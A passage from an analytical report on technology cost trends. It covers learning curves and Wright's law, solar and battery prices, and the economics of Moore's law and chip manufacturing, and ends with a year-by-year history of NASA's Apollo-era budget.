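The first term comes from yearly surprises that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these figures, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With thirty yearly changes instead of five, the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to 33.

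Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors with more than 6,000 hindcasts, using six years of prices to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. They were larger than a simple random walk implies because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by a similar one, so the researchers adjusted the model. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict.

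These results support the persistence of trends that already exist, but the hindcasts probably make those trends look somewhat more durable than they are. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A technology whose price stopped falling early in its record might have been among those dropped. Coal has been produced in enormous quantities, yet its inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated about threefold over 150 years with no clear trend.

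*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), a later study of 51 technologies, applied the random-walk approach to Wright's law. Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's, even though the researchers gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. They showed that this happens because cumulative production adds up many years of output, so a bad year hardly changes it and it rises almost as smoothly as time does.

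Their estimates can also be used to split each technology's growth into spending and efficiency. The table below gives their average rates as yearly percentages, with spending calculated as output times unit cost.

| Technology | Cost | Output | Spending | Learning rate | Share of output growth from lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −45% | +80% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −36% | +87% | +20% | 38% | 71% |
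| Laser diodes | −25% | +103% | +51% | 17% | 41% |
| Solar panels | −11% | +37% | +21% | 23% | 38% |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | +9% | +7% | 13% | 25% |
| Wind turbines | −4% | +40% | +35% | 5% | 11% |

Disk drive production grew 80% a year on flat spending, while growth in wind turbine production depended almost entirely on buyers spending more. Costs fell steadily for both. Some of the learning rates are doubtful. For example, the implied rate for milk is 83%, because its cost fell 2% a year while output grew less than 1%. Lafond and colleagues attribute such values to their method of estimating an industry's production before its records began. It seems more likely that milk became cheaper mainly for reasons unrelated to how much dairies had produced.

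### Does production cause the fall in cost?

A learning curve could appear even if production had no effect on cost. When a product gets cheaper for some other reason, customers buy more of it, so cumulative production rises as the cost falls. Suppose research done elsewhere cuts the cost by 5% a year, demand would grow 10% a year at constant prices, and buyers take 1.5% more for each 1% drop in price. Output then grows 17.5% a year, and fitting Wright's law to these figures gives *b* = 0.29 and an apparent learning rate of 18%. Nordhaus made this criticism of learning curves in 2014.

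Including time in the calculation should separate the two influences, but time and cumulative production usually rise together so closely that the results are unstable. Researchers need data from a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American war production between 1940 and 1945 to separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of time. The armed forces ordered weapons according to what they needed at the front, so orders rose enormously, levelled off and then dropped. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour needed for each car kept falling after the peak, and formed an approximately straight line when plotted against cumulative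 production on logarithmic axes.

The researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with time.

| Data | Number of series | Cost decline per month | Learning rate | Share of decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of individual munitions | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
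| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time each accounted for about half of the decline. In the version published in *The Journal of Economic History*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) again describe the proportions as roughly similar. Once they allowed for experience and time, the volume of production in a given month made almost no difference, so the gains did not come simply from running larger factories.

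The evidence is strongest for labour hours, where each plant or product has a monthly record. For each munition, the researchers had only an early and a late cost. The contract prices cover just seven branches, and the effect of experience on them is not statistically distinguishable from zero once time is included. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect disappeared. Their estimates also depend on assumptions about how much each industry had produced before the war, although they found no plausible assumption that raised time's share above about 70%.

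Lafond and colleagues also cite less favourable findings by other historians of wartime production. One study found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped improving when production slowed, and another found that additional machinery explained most of the gains in building Liberty cargo ships. The government and its contractors bought equipment and paid for research throughout the war, so some of the improvement attributed to time may also have come from spending. If so, half is a low estimate of the share that depends on money.

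Still, the study gives good reason to reject both extreme positions. If half of the 10% yearly decline in the earlier example came from time, a halt in production growth would gradually slow the decline towards 5%, rather than leave it at 10% or end it.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels have the most widely studied learning curve of any modern product. Companies usually price them by the watt of capacity in full sunlight. Farmer and Lafond put the price at $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. In a study of 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 23% for solar panels, close to the 20.2% average of earlier studies.

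Farmer and Lafond used prices up to 2013 to forecast that solar panel prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels in 2030 would cost as much as in 2013 or more. This implies a central forecast of 27 cents a watt for 2024, in 2013 dollars. Wholesale panels from China sold for roughly 10 cents a watt in 2024, or about 7.5 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast was more than three times too high, but the actual price was still within their formula's 95% prediction interval.

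Wright's law did not predict the price any better. The world had installed about 140 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2013 and more than 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024, which is four doublings. At a learning rate of 23% per doubling, the price should have fallen to about 29 cents, but it fell about 45% per doubling. The price fell faster even though the yearly growth of cumulative capacity had slowed from about 37% to 28%.

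Some of that fall may not last. Manufacturers, most of them Chinese, had built far more factories than they could keep busy, and in 2024 many sold panels below cost. Wright's law describes cost, but researchers often have data only on prices, which also depend on competition and on how much spare capacity an industry has.

Low panel prices changed what was driving the growth of solar power. Over the decades covered by the table above, rising spending accounted for about 62% of the growth in panel output. From 2013 to 2024, annual installations rose about fifteenfold, from 40 to 600 gigawatts, while spending on panels rose only about 1.4-fold after inflation. Rising spending therefore accounted for about one eighth of the growth, and cheaper panels for the rest. Total spending on solar power rose much more than spending on panels, because land, wiring and installation have not become cheaper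 as quickly as panels have.

Batteries followed a similar course from a later start. Lithium-ion packs for cars cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. Over the same years, annual demand for lithium-ion batteries of all kinds grew from a few tens of gigawatt-hours to around 1,000. If car packs were typical of the whole market, falling prices would account for roughly two thirds of that growth. The true share is probably lower, because the small cells in phones and laptops were already much cheaper than car packs in 2010. Batteries also show a limit to learning. Pack prices rose in 2022 when lithium became expensive, and raw materials make up a growing share of the cost as manufacturing gets cheaper.

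Using a learning curve to forecast when a cost will reach a given level also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 by 2040. That central case depends on launch demand as well as technology, because it assumes that the payload sent to orbit will keep growing 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. The learning rate also changed around 2010, when launch costs began to fall faster with each doubling.

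### Efficiency that depends on spending

If spending on a product that follows Wright's law can grow only at a rate *s*, perhaps because it has reached its ceiling, production settles at a growth rate of *s* / (1 − *b*), and cost falls at *b* times that rate. With a 20% learning rate and spending that grows with the economy at 5% a year, production grows about 7.5% a year and cost falls 2.3%. Before the limit, when spending grew 26% a year, cost fell 10% a year.

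This changes the result for the hypothetical industry at the beginning of the report, whose output grew 4× a year while price-performance improved 1.4×. The earlier calculation assumed that price-performance would keep improving 1.4× a year after spending reached its ceiling, which gave output growth of 1.47× a year. But if all the improvement came from learning, with a rate of about 15%, price-performance would eventually improve by only 1.6% a year and output would grow 1.07×. If half came from learning and half from time, as in the wartime estimates, output would grow about 1.28×. The gain from learning would also fade quickly. An industry that quadruples its output every year makes three quarters of everything it has ever made in the latest year, so one year of flat output would cut that gain by more than half.

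The slowdown in cost declines can be postponed if lower prices draw in enough new purchases, because the added production lowers prices again. This cycle sustains itself if the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% drop in price, multiplied by the learning exponent *b*, is at least 1. With a 20% learning rate, a 1% price cut would have to increase purchases by more than 3%. Few products have demand that responsive for long, so most need some other source of growing demand, such as subsidies, a new use or a growing population. Disk drives, with a *b* of about 0.9, needed an increase of only a little more than 1%.

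A falling price therefore doesn't show that a trend will continue once spending stops growing. Cost data from periods when purchases stopped growing are more useful evidence, but most industries in these databases have never had such a period.

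## Moore's law and the rising cost of keeping it going

Moore's law is the best-known efficiency-driven trend. For about half a century, the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubled roughly every two years, and for most of that time each transistor also got cheaper. Unlike most industries with learning curves, the chip industry also had a long period when its sales grew no faster than the world economy, so its records help show how much the improvement depended on rising spending.

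### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. A chip with few components wastes most of its package, which was then the main expense. A chip with too many probably contains a defect, and the manufacturer has to throw it away. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

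By 1975 the most complex chips had come close to that number. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100, or 42% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, to cleverness, his term for designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought designers could get at most another factor of four this way, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

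Growth slowed immediately, but by less than Moore had forecast. Chip area and line width stayed close to their earlier trends, which together imply that components per chip doubled about every 21 months. Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) traces the popular figure of 18 months to memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore denied ever giving that figure, and a doubling about every 24 months held for some 40 years.

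### From density to cost

Moore's law is about the number of components, and more components don't have to be cheaper. A company could fit four times as many on a chip by making the chip four times as large. Flamm connected the two with an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per area × chip area) / components per chip

He then put in typical values. Every three years, a new generation of equipment drew lines about 30% narrower, which halved the area of each component. A chip with four times as many components therefore needed only twice the area. The cost of processing a given area of usable silicon stayed roughly constant, because wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) got larger and fewer chips were defective. The cost per component therefore halved every three years, a fall of 21% a year.

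Actual prices fell faster than Flamm's calculation implied. He reports that quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. He thought the difference most likely arose because he had assumed that chips doubled in area each generation. If chips grew less than that, designers were still packing components more tightly than finer lines alone allowed, even though Moore had expected this source of progress to run out. In the late 1990s prices fell by more than 60% a year, a pace Flamm did not expect to last.

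### Computing costs before and after the chip

The cost of computing started falling quickly well before Moore's law. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices by the cost of performing standard tasks, beginning with a clerk adding figures by hand. From 1850 to 2006 the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and almost all of that drop came after the decline sped up around 1944.

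The table converts his estimates into the factor by which the computing that a dollar buys grew each year.

| Period | Main technologies | Computing per dollar, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Clerks, mechanical and electromechanical calculators | 1.01× |
| 1945 to 1955 | Vacuum tubes | 1.57× |
| 1955 to 1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 1.53× |
| 1965 to 1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 1.44× |
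| 1975 to 1985 | Microprocessors | 1.24× |
| 1985 to 1995 | Microprocessors | 2.10× |
| 1995 to 2006 | Microprocessors | 1.84× |

Price-performance was already growing more than 1.5× a year when computers ran on vacuum tubes. The cost of computing kept falling as engineers moved to transistors and then to microprocessors. Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1970s. He also had to link different performance tests, because no single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, and he left out software. These problems could change the estimated rate for any one decade, but they are small compared with a trend that covers twelve powers of ten.

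### Cost per transistor since 2012

In the chip industry's first decades, the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a company that develops stacked chips, argued that the cost had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, began mass production of that generation in 2012.

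Or-Bach had a commercial interest in this claim, since stacking is an alternative to making transistors smaller. But Milind Shah of Google agreed with him at an industry conference in 2023. Or-Bach reports that Shah described the cost as flat since the 28-nanometre generation, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a slight increase in Shah's data.

The cost now seems to be rising faster. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with TSMC's N5 process, which entered mass production in 2020. For A16, one of TSMC's newest processes, he estimates about $11, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin's consultancy sells the full model to subscribers, and he had to piece together many of its inputs. He is more confident that the cost is rising than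 he is in the exact amounts, and even the low end of his range for A16 is well above $5.40.

Logic circuits are still shrinking, but on-chip memory (SRAM) has almost stopped. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, an SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E process is the same size as in N5. TSMC and Intel claim density gains of just under 20% for the generation after that.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that computation was still getting cheaper rapidly once they took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the fall in cost had slowed since the mid-2010s. If the cost of a transistor stays the same, a dollar can buy more computing only when each transistor does more useful work. Graphics processors achieve this by running many simple calculations at once, and AI chips go further by using less precise numbers.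 These gains come from clever design, which Moore expected to run out. Designers have repeatedly found more improvements than he predicted, but each can be made only once, whereas shrinking a transistor used to make it possible to shrink it again.

### The research behind each doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the 18-fold rise that Jones reported in the research effort needed to double chip density. The paper adds up chip companies' research spending and divides it by the pay of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the yearly growth rate of chip density divided by this number. Because density grew at a steady rate, productivity fell in proportion as the number of researchers rose. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, an 18-fold rise is about 7% a year,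 or a doubling every ten years.

The figure of 18 depends on which companies the researchers counted. According to the blog Nintil, Intel dominates the result. Intel was founded in 1968, so its research started from almost nothing and its growth since then looks enormous. Counting large, older companies that already had research laboratories gives a smaller increase.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether research productivity is falling. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so it is not surprising that the next doubling needs many more researchers. Each researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971, and productivity seems to have fallen only if we expect constant effort to produce a constant percentage gain. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect the cost of continuing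 Moore's law, since a company that wants another doubling has to pay for all the researchers it takes.

### What a chip factory costs

Manufacturing equipment became more expensive too. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a machine for Intel's first factory in 1968 cost about $12,000, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The newer machines processed about as many wafers an hour as the old ones, but each wafer had sixteen times the area, so the cost of a machine relative to the silicon it could process had risen about 60-fold. Transistors still got cheaper because density had risen several thousand-fold.

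Moore expected construction of the first $3 billion factory to begin by 1998. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the N5 process and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and its successor, A16. At the last major transition, companies could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment. The newest processes use a different transistor structure and supply power from the back of the chip, which makes much of the old equipment unsuitable.

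Much of the increase in factory costs since the 1990s came from building larger factories. Moore's estimates were for a plant processing about 22,000 eight-inch wafers a month. A modern plant processing 50,000 twelve-inch wafers a month handles about five times as much silicon. Per area of silicon processed, an N5 factory cost about as much as Moore's $3 billion plant, before adjusting for inflation, while an N2 factory costs nearly twice as much. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that factories became much more expensive for their capacity only in the last few years.

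In Flamm's identity, the cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the cost of processing a given area. For decades the processing cost barely changed, so the cost per transistor fell almost as fast as density rose. If the whole processing cost had risen between N5 and N2 by the same percentage as the cost of the factory, density would have had to rise by about 80% to keep the cost per transistor the same.

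### The industry's share of world output

In 1995 Moore was as worried about money as about technology. He calculated that chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and would, on trend, reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He wrote that a share much above 1% "would certainly surprise" him, and he expected finances to control the pace of technological progress.

The table's sales figures come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, and are divided by rounded estimates of world GDP at market exchange rates. The figures for 2025 onwards are from the WSTS forecast of December 2026, as reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

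| Year | Chip sales | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $144 billion | 0.5% |
| 2005 | $227 billion | 0.5% |
| 2015 | $335 billion | 0.4% |
| 2025 | $796 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803 billion | 1.4% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $2,599 billion | 2.0% |

The share stopped rising in the late 1990s, at about half the level Moore had thought possible, and stayed there for more than two decades. Under the forecast, it then triples in two years. In June 2026, WSTS expected a semiconductor market of about $1.5 trillion in 2026 and $1.9 trillion in 2027 (Huang 2026, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*). Its forecast for 2027 had risen by about $700 billion in six months.

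Most of the expected increase comes from memory, with sales rising from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026. WSTS attributes this to demand from AI data centres and to higher prices, so the amount of memory sold rises less than 4.4-fold. Excluding memory, chip sales rise from about 0.5% of world output in 2025 to 0.6% in 2026 and 0.8% in 2027. The jump in the total share could partly reverse if memory becomes cheaper again.

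It is unclear what ceiling applies to chips. Moore chose his 1% ceiling because he believed earlier industries such as cars had never come near it, but carmakers' sales now amount to about 2% of world output. Chips are parts of other products, so chip sales cannot exceed spending on the products that contain them. Worldwide spending on information technology is roughly 5% of output. If we treat that as a generous ceiling, chip sales have fewer than two doublings left after 2026. At the growth rate that WSTS expects for 2027, they would reach it by about 2030.

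Research and equipment take a much smaller share of world output. If chip companies spent about 15% of sales on research, which is towards the low end for American firms, their research spending was about 0.1% of world output in 2025. Bajarin expects spending on chipmaking equipment to reach $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, which is another 0.1%.

Unless chip sales grow faster than world output, they would probably limit research spending long before world output does. If the number of researchers grows 7% a year and their pay rises with output per worker, research's share of world output grows about 6% a year and would take nearly 40 years to go from 0.1% to 1%. But companies pay for research out of sales. If sales stayed at a fixed share of output, research would grow from 15% to a third of sales in about 13 years, leaving companies little for factories.

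### An efficiency trend or a slow spending trend?

By the definition used for other industries, Moore's law was an efficiency-driven trend until at least the 1990s. According to Flamm's figures, American chip manufacturing rose from 0.13% of US GDP in 1975 to 0.70% in 1995, so spending grew about 12% a year after inflation, while chip prices fell roughly 30% a year. Measured in logarithms, spending accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in chip output, and falling prices account for the rest. The true share of spending was somewhat higher because much of the industry's growth took place outside the United States.

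These prices already include the cost of research, so the 18-fold rise in research effort doesn't reduce the measured gain in price-performance. But the gain would probably have been smaller if companies had kept their research at its 1971 level. On this view, Moore's law was an efficiency trend funded by growing markets. Moore credited a "fantastically elastic market", in which lower prices kept creating new uses for chips.

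There are also reasons to see Moore's law as a slow spending trend. American chip manufacturing grew from 0.04% of US GDP in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997, more than four doublings in 39 years. Research and equipment costs rose throughout. In 1995 Moore warned that capital costs were rising much faster than revenue, and that companies could no longer make up the difference by running their factories more efficiently.

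The best evidence on whether the gains depended on chips taking a growing share of output comes from the years after that share stopped rising in the late 1990s. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar grew 1.84× a year from 1995 to 2006, among the fastest rates in his record. The cost per transistor kept falling until about 2012, some 15 years after the share levelled off. If the gains had depended on a growing share, they should have faded much sooner. Growing markets may still have helped, because chip sales rose with the world economy and a larger part of the revenue probably went to research.

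The reason the decline then stopped is less clear. The industry may have lacked money for research, but TechInsights also describes a physical limit. Devices have reached the scale of atoms and leak current, so companies have had to change the devices' structure at considerable expense. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both would slow progress at about the same time, and no other industry made the same chips with a larger budget for comparison.

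Since then, the trend has come to depend more on spending. When the cost per transistor is flat, doubling the number of transistors takes twice the money, so all of the growth comes from spending. If the cost per transistor doubles, as in Bajarin's estimate for AI chips, doubling the number takes four times the money. Better design still lowers the cost of a computation, but more slowly than in the 1990s.

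Bajarin argues that only demand for AI is large enough to pay for the newest factories, and without it progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically. He sells research to investors in these companies, who benefit if the spending continues, but sales figures partly support him. WSTS expects sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, to rise 55% in 2026, compared with 20% for analogue chips and less than 1% for sensors.

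## The Apollo budget from 1961 to 1973

The Apollo programme landed twelve American astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Unlike chipmakers, whose customers around the world bought more as prices fell, it had a single customer, the US government, and a goal it could complete. The government funded it through the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), whose spending rose eightfold in five years to a peak in 1966. By the time the first crew landed, NASA's spending had fallen by more than a quarter.

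### NASA's budget year by year

Budget authority is the money that Congress allows an agency to commit, and outlays are what the Treasury pays out, often a year or two later. Fiscal years then ran from July to June and were named for the year in which they ended, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965.

The table takes budget authority from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and outlays from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The outlay series starts in 1962, so the outlays for 1960 and 1961 are calculated from NASA's share of federal spending in those years. The GDP figures are for fiscal years and also come from the Government Printing Office.

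| Fiscal year | Budget authority ($ billion) | Outlays ($ billion) | Outlays, share of federal spending | Outlays, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 0.14% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 1.26 | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 2.55 | 2.3% | 0.43% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 4.17 | 3.5% | 0.65% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 5.09 | 4.3% | 0.74% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 5.93 | 4.4% | 0.79% |
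| 1967 | 4.97 | 5.43 | 3.4% | 0.67% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 4.72 | 2.7% | 0.54% |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 2.3% | 0.45% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.9% | 0.37% |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 3.38 | 1.6% | 0.31% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 3.42 | 1.5% | 0.29% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 3.31 | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 3.26 | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 3.27 | 1.0% | 0.21% |

Between 1961 and 1966 outlays doubled almost exactly three times, growing 52% a year. They doubled 2.9 times after inflation and 2.5 times as a share of GDP. Growth was fastest early on, with outlays doubling in 1963, and slowed to 63% in 1964 and 17% in 1966.

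Budget authority stopped growing more abruptly than outlays. It grew by a factor of 1.74 a year from 1961 to 1964, stayed almost flat for two years and then fell. Outlays kept rising until 1966 because contractors were still doing work that Congress had funded earlier. They grew 22% in 1965, although Congress had already stopped raising the budget. Railroad mileage lagged behind spending in the same way.

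Apollo's funding grew faster than NASA's. According to American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*, Congress gave the programme $160 million in 1962 and $617 million in 1963. The items listed for 1964 add up to about $2.2 billion, and funding peaked at $2.97 billion in 1966. Funding therefore doubled 4.2 times in the four years from 1962 to 1966, and Apollo's share of NASA's budget authority rose from 9% to 57%.

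### Why spending peaked before the landing

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space goal the United States could reach before the Soviets. The answer quickly raised Apollo's budget for the next fiscal year. Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5* puts the original request at $29.5 million and the final appropriation at $160 million.

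James Webb, who ran NASA, did not expect this mood to last. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes his largely unsuccessful attempts to commit the president and Congress to long-term funding. He also set the first cost estimates as high as he could, at about $20 billion through the end of the decade, so that NASA could finish the job even if it received less than it asked for. For fiscal 1964, Kennedy requested $5.7 billion and Congress granted $5.1 billion.

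Apollo's costs would have peaked before the landing even with full support. In The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the space-policy analyst Casey Dreier explains that spending on a development project is usually highest while engineers design and test the hardware, and falls once it is ready to use. Apollo followed this pattern. Funding for rocket engines fell from $166 million in 1965 to $19 million in 1968. Spending peaked in 1966 for the command and service modules, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, and in 1967 for the lunar module, which took them down to the surface. Operations then became the largest item, at $546 million in 1969.

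Private contractors did most of this work and took most of the cuts. NASA's own staff of scientists and engineers grew from 13,556 in June 1966 to 13,851 in June 1968 (NASA, 2023), although the agency's outlays fell by a fifth over those two years.

### Vietnam and domestic programmes

NASA competed for money with the Vietnam War and the social programmes of the 1960s. The table shows federal outlays in billions of dollars.

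| | 1965 | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 48.8 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Social Security | 17.5 | 27.3 | 49.1 |
| Health and human services | 4.7 | 15.4 | 25.6 |
| NASA | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| All federal outlays | 118.2 | 183.6 | 245.7 |

The Vietnam War cannot explain why NASA's budget stopped growing. Congress set the fiscal 1964 and 1965 budgets before the United States sent large ground forces to Vietnam, and military spending fell by $3.8 billion between those two years. The war is a more plausible explanation for the later decline in NASA's budget. Military spending rose by $32 billion from 1965 to 1969, and in 1968 Congress would agree to a tax increase to help pay for it only if the government cut other spending by $6 billion.

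After 1969 the Vietnam War cost less, but NASA did not benefit. Over the next four years, military spending fell by $5.7 billion and total federal outlays rose by $62 billion, while NASA's budget fell by almost another $1 billion. Social Security and health accounted for about half of the increase in federal outlays.

Congress mostly protected the Moon landing and cut what was supposed to follow it. For fiscal 1968 NASA requested $5.1 billion and received $4.6 billion. Congress cut the request for Apollo by 2% and the request for Apollo Applications, a programme to use the same rockets and spacecraft for longer missions, by 31%.

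### Nixon and the cancelled missions

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, six months before the first landing. That September a group led by his vice president proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, a base on the Moon and a human mission to Mars. Nixon rejected the Mars goal. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2018) reports that the White House chose to treat space as part of the "day in and day out" business of government, which had to compete with everything else for money. *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (Logsdon, 2014) dates the turn away from human exploration to late 1969 and early 1970.

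In February 1970 NASA's administrator, Tom Paine, requested $3.33 billion for fiscal 1971, according to AmericaSpace's *‘A Nation of Quitters’* (2015). Apollo's budget fell by nearly half, to less than $1 billion. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that this reduction eliminated Apollo 20, and that a further cut of $50 million in September led NASA to cancel two more landings. In 1971 Nixon considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well, because he feared the effect of an accident in an election year.

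That $50 million was about 0.2% of the $25.8 billion that Dreier calculates for the whole programme. NASA had already paid for the rockets, so extra landings were cheap by Apollo's standards, but each one still risked the crew's lives. The political reward had also shrunk by then. Spaceflight History's *Apollo's End* (2015) describes public interest fading rapidly after the first landing, and NASA's *After Apollo, What Next?* records that by 1971 Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, was complaining of apathy "or worse".

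After inflation, NASA's budget authority halved between 1965 and 1971, and two thirds of that fall had happened by fiscal 1969, the last budget passed under President Johnson. This supports Logsdon's remark to The Space Review that the retreat from the Moon "had several parents", though Nixon often gets the blame for ending Apollo.

### The Manhattan Project and energy research

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares Apollo with the Manhattan Project and the research into new energy sources that followed the 1970s oil crises. The table gives costs in 2008 dollars.

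| | Fiscal years | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its height | 1975–1980 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Apollo's peak in this table is 0.4% of GDP rather than 0.79% because the table counts only the Apollo programme, not the rest of NASA. The table's total is also lower than Dreier's, which includes facilities, salaries and overhead. The Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but the two percentages it gives are consistent only with 1944 or 1945, when federal spending exceeded 40% of GDP, compared with about 25% in 1946.

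These distinctions probably explain why AI forecasters' figures for Apollo-era spending range from 0.5% to 2.2% of GDP. NASA's spending averaged about 0.5% of GDP from 1961 to 1972 and peaked at 0.8%. The 2.2% figure matches Apollo's share of federal spending, which someone may have mistaken for a share of GDP.

Funding rose and then fell quickly in all three cases, but the declines had different causes. Funding for the Manhattan Project fell because the project had produced its bombs and the war was over. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheaper fuel, less imported oil and a cleaner environment. It achieved none of them decisively, but its funding still shrank in the 1980s as oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew support.

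Spending doesn't always end when a goal is reached. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's work, and after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the commission's budget grew to around $1.8 billion a year. That was about 0.5% of GDP, more than the Manhattan Project had taken at its height.

### What set the limit

The economy could have paid for much more than Apollo. Military spending rose from 7.1% of GDP in 1965 to 9.3% in 1968, an increase almost three times as large as NASA's peak budget. US output in 2025 was $30.8 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026), so NASA's peak share of 0.79% would have been $243 billion, about ten times what the agency received that year. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* estimates that the whole lunar effort would have cost $702 billion in 2019 if it had taken the same share of the economy as it originally did.

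Affordability would have limited the trend if it had continued. If outlays had kept growing 1.52× a year after 1966, they would have reached 8.3% of GDP by 1973, more than the armed forces' share that year. NASA's budget stopped growing about three doublings below that level.

The size of the job explains the peak much better. Webb estimated that Apollo would cost $20 billion, and Dreier finds that NASA spent $20.6 billion directly on it. A programme with a fixed total and a deadline can use only a limited amount of money in any one year, and extra money in 1967 would not have led to a second Moon landing programme without demand for one. Apollo's completion also accounts for most of the early decline. From 1966 to 1969, Apollo's funding fell by $0.94 billion, which was 80% of the $1.18 billion fall in NASA's budget authority.

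But Apollo's completion doesn't explain why nothing replaced it. NASA had proposals ready, and the money freed when development ended could have paid for some of them without a budget increase. Neither Johnson nor Nixon was willing to spend it that way, and Congress had begun cutting the follow-on programmes two years before the Moon landing.

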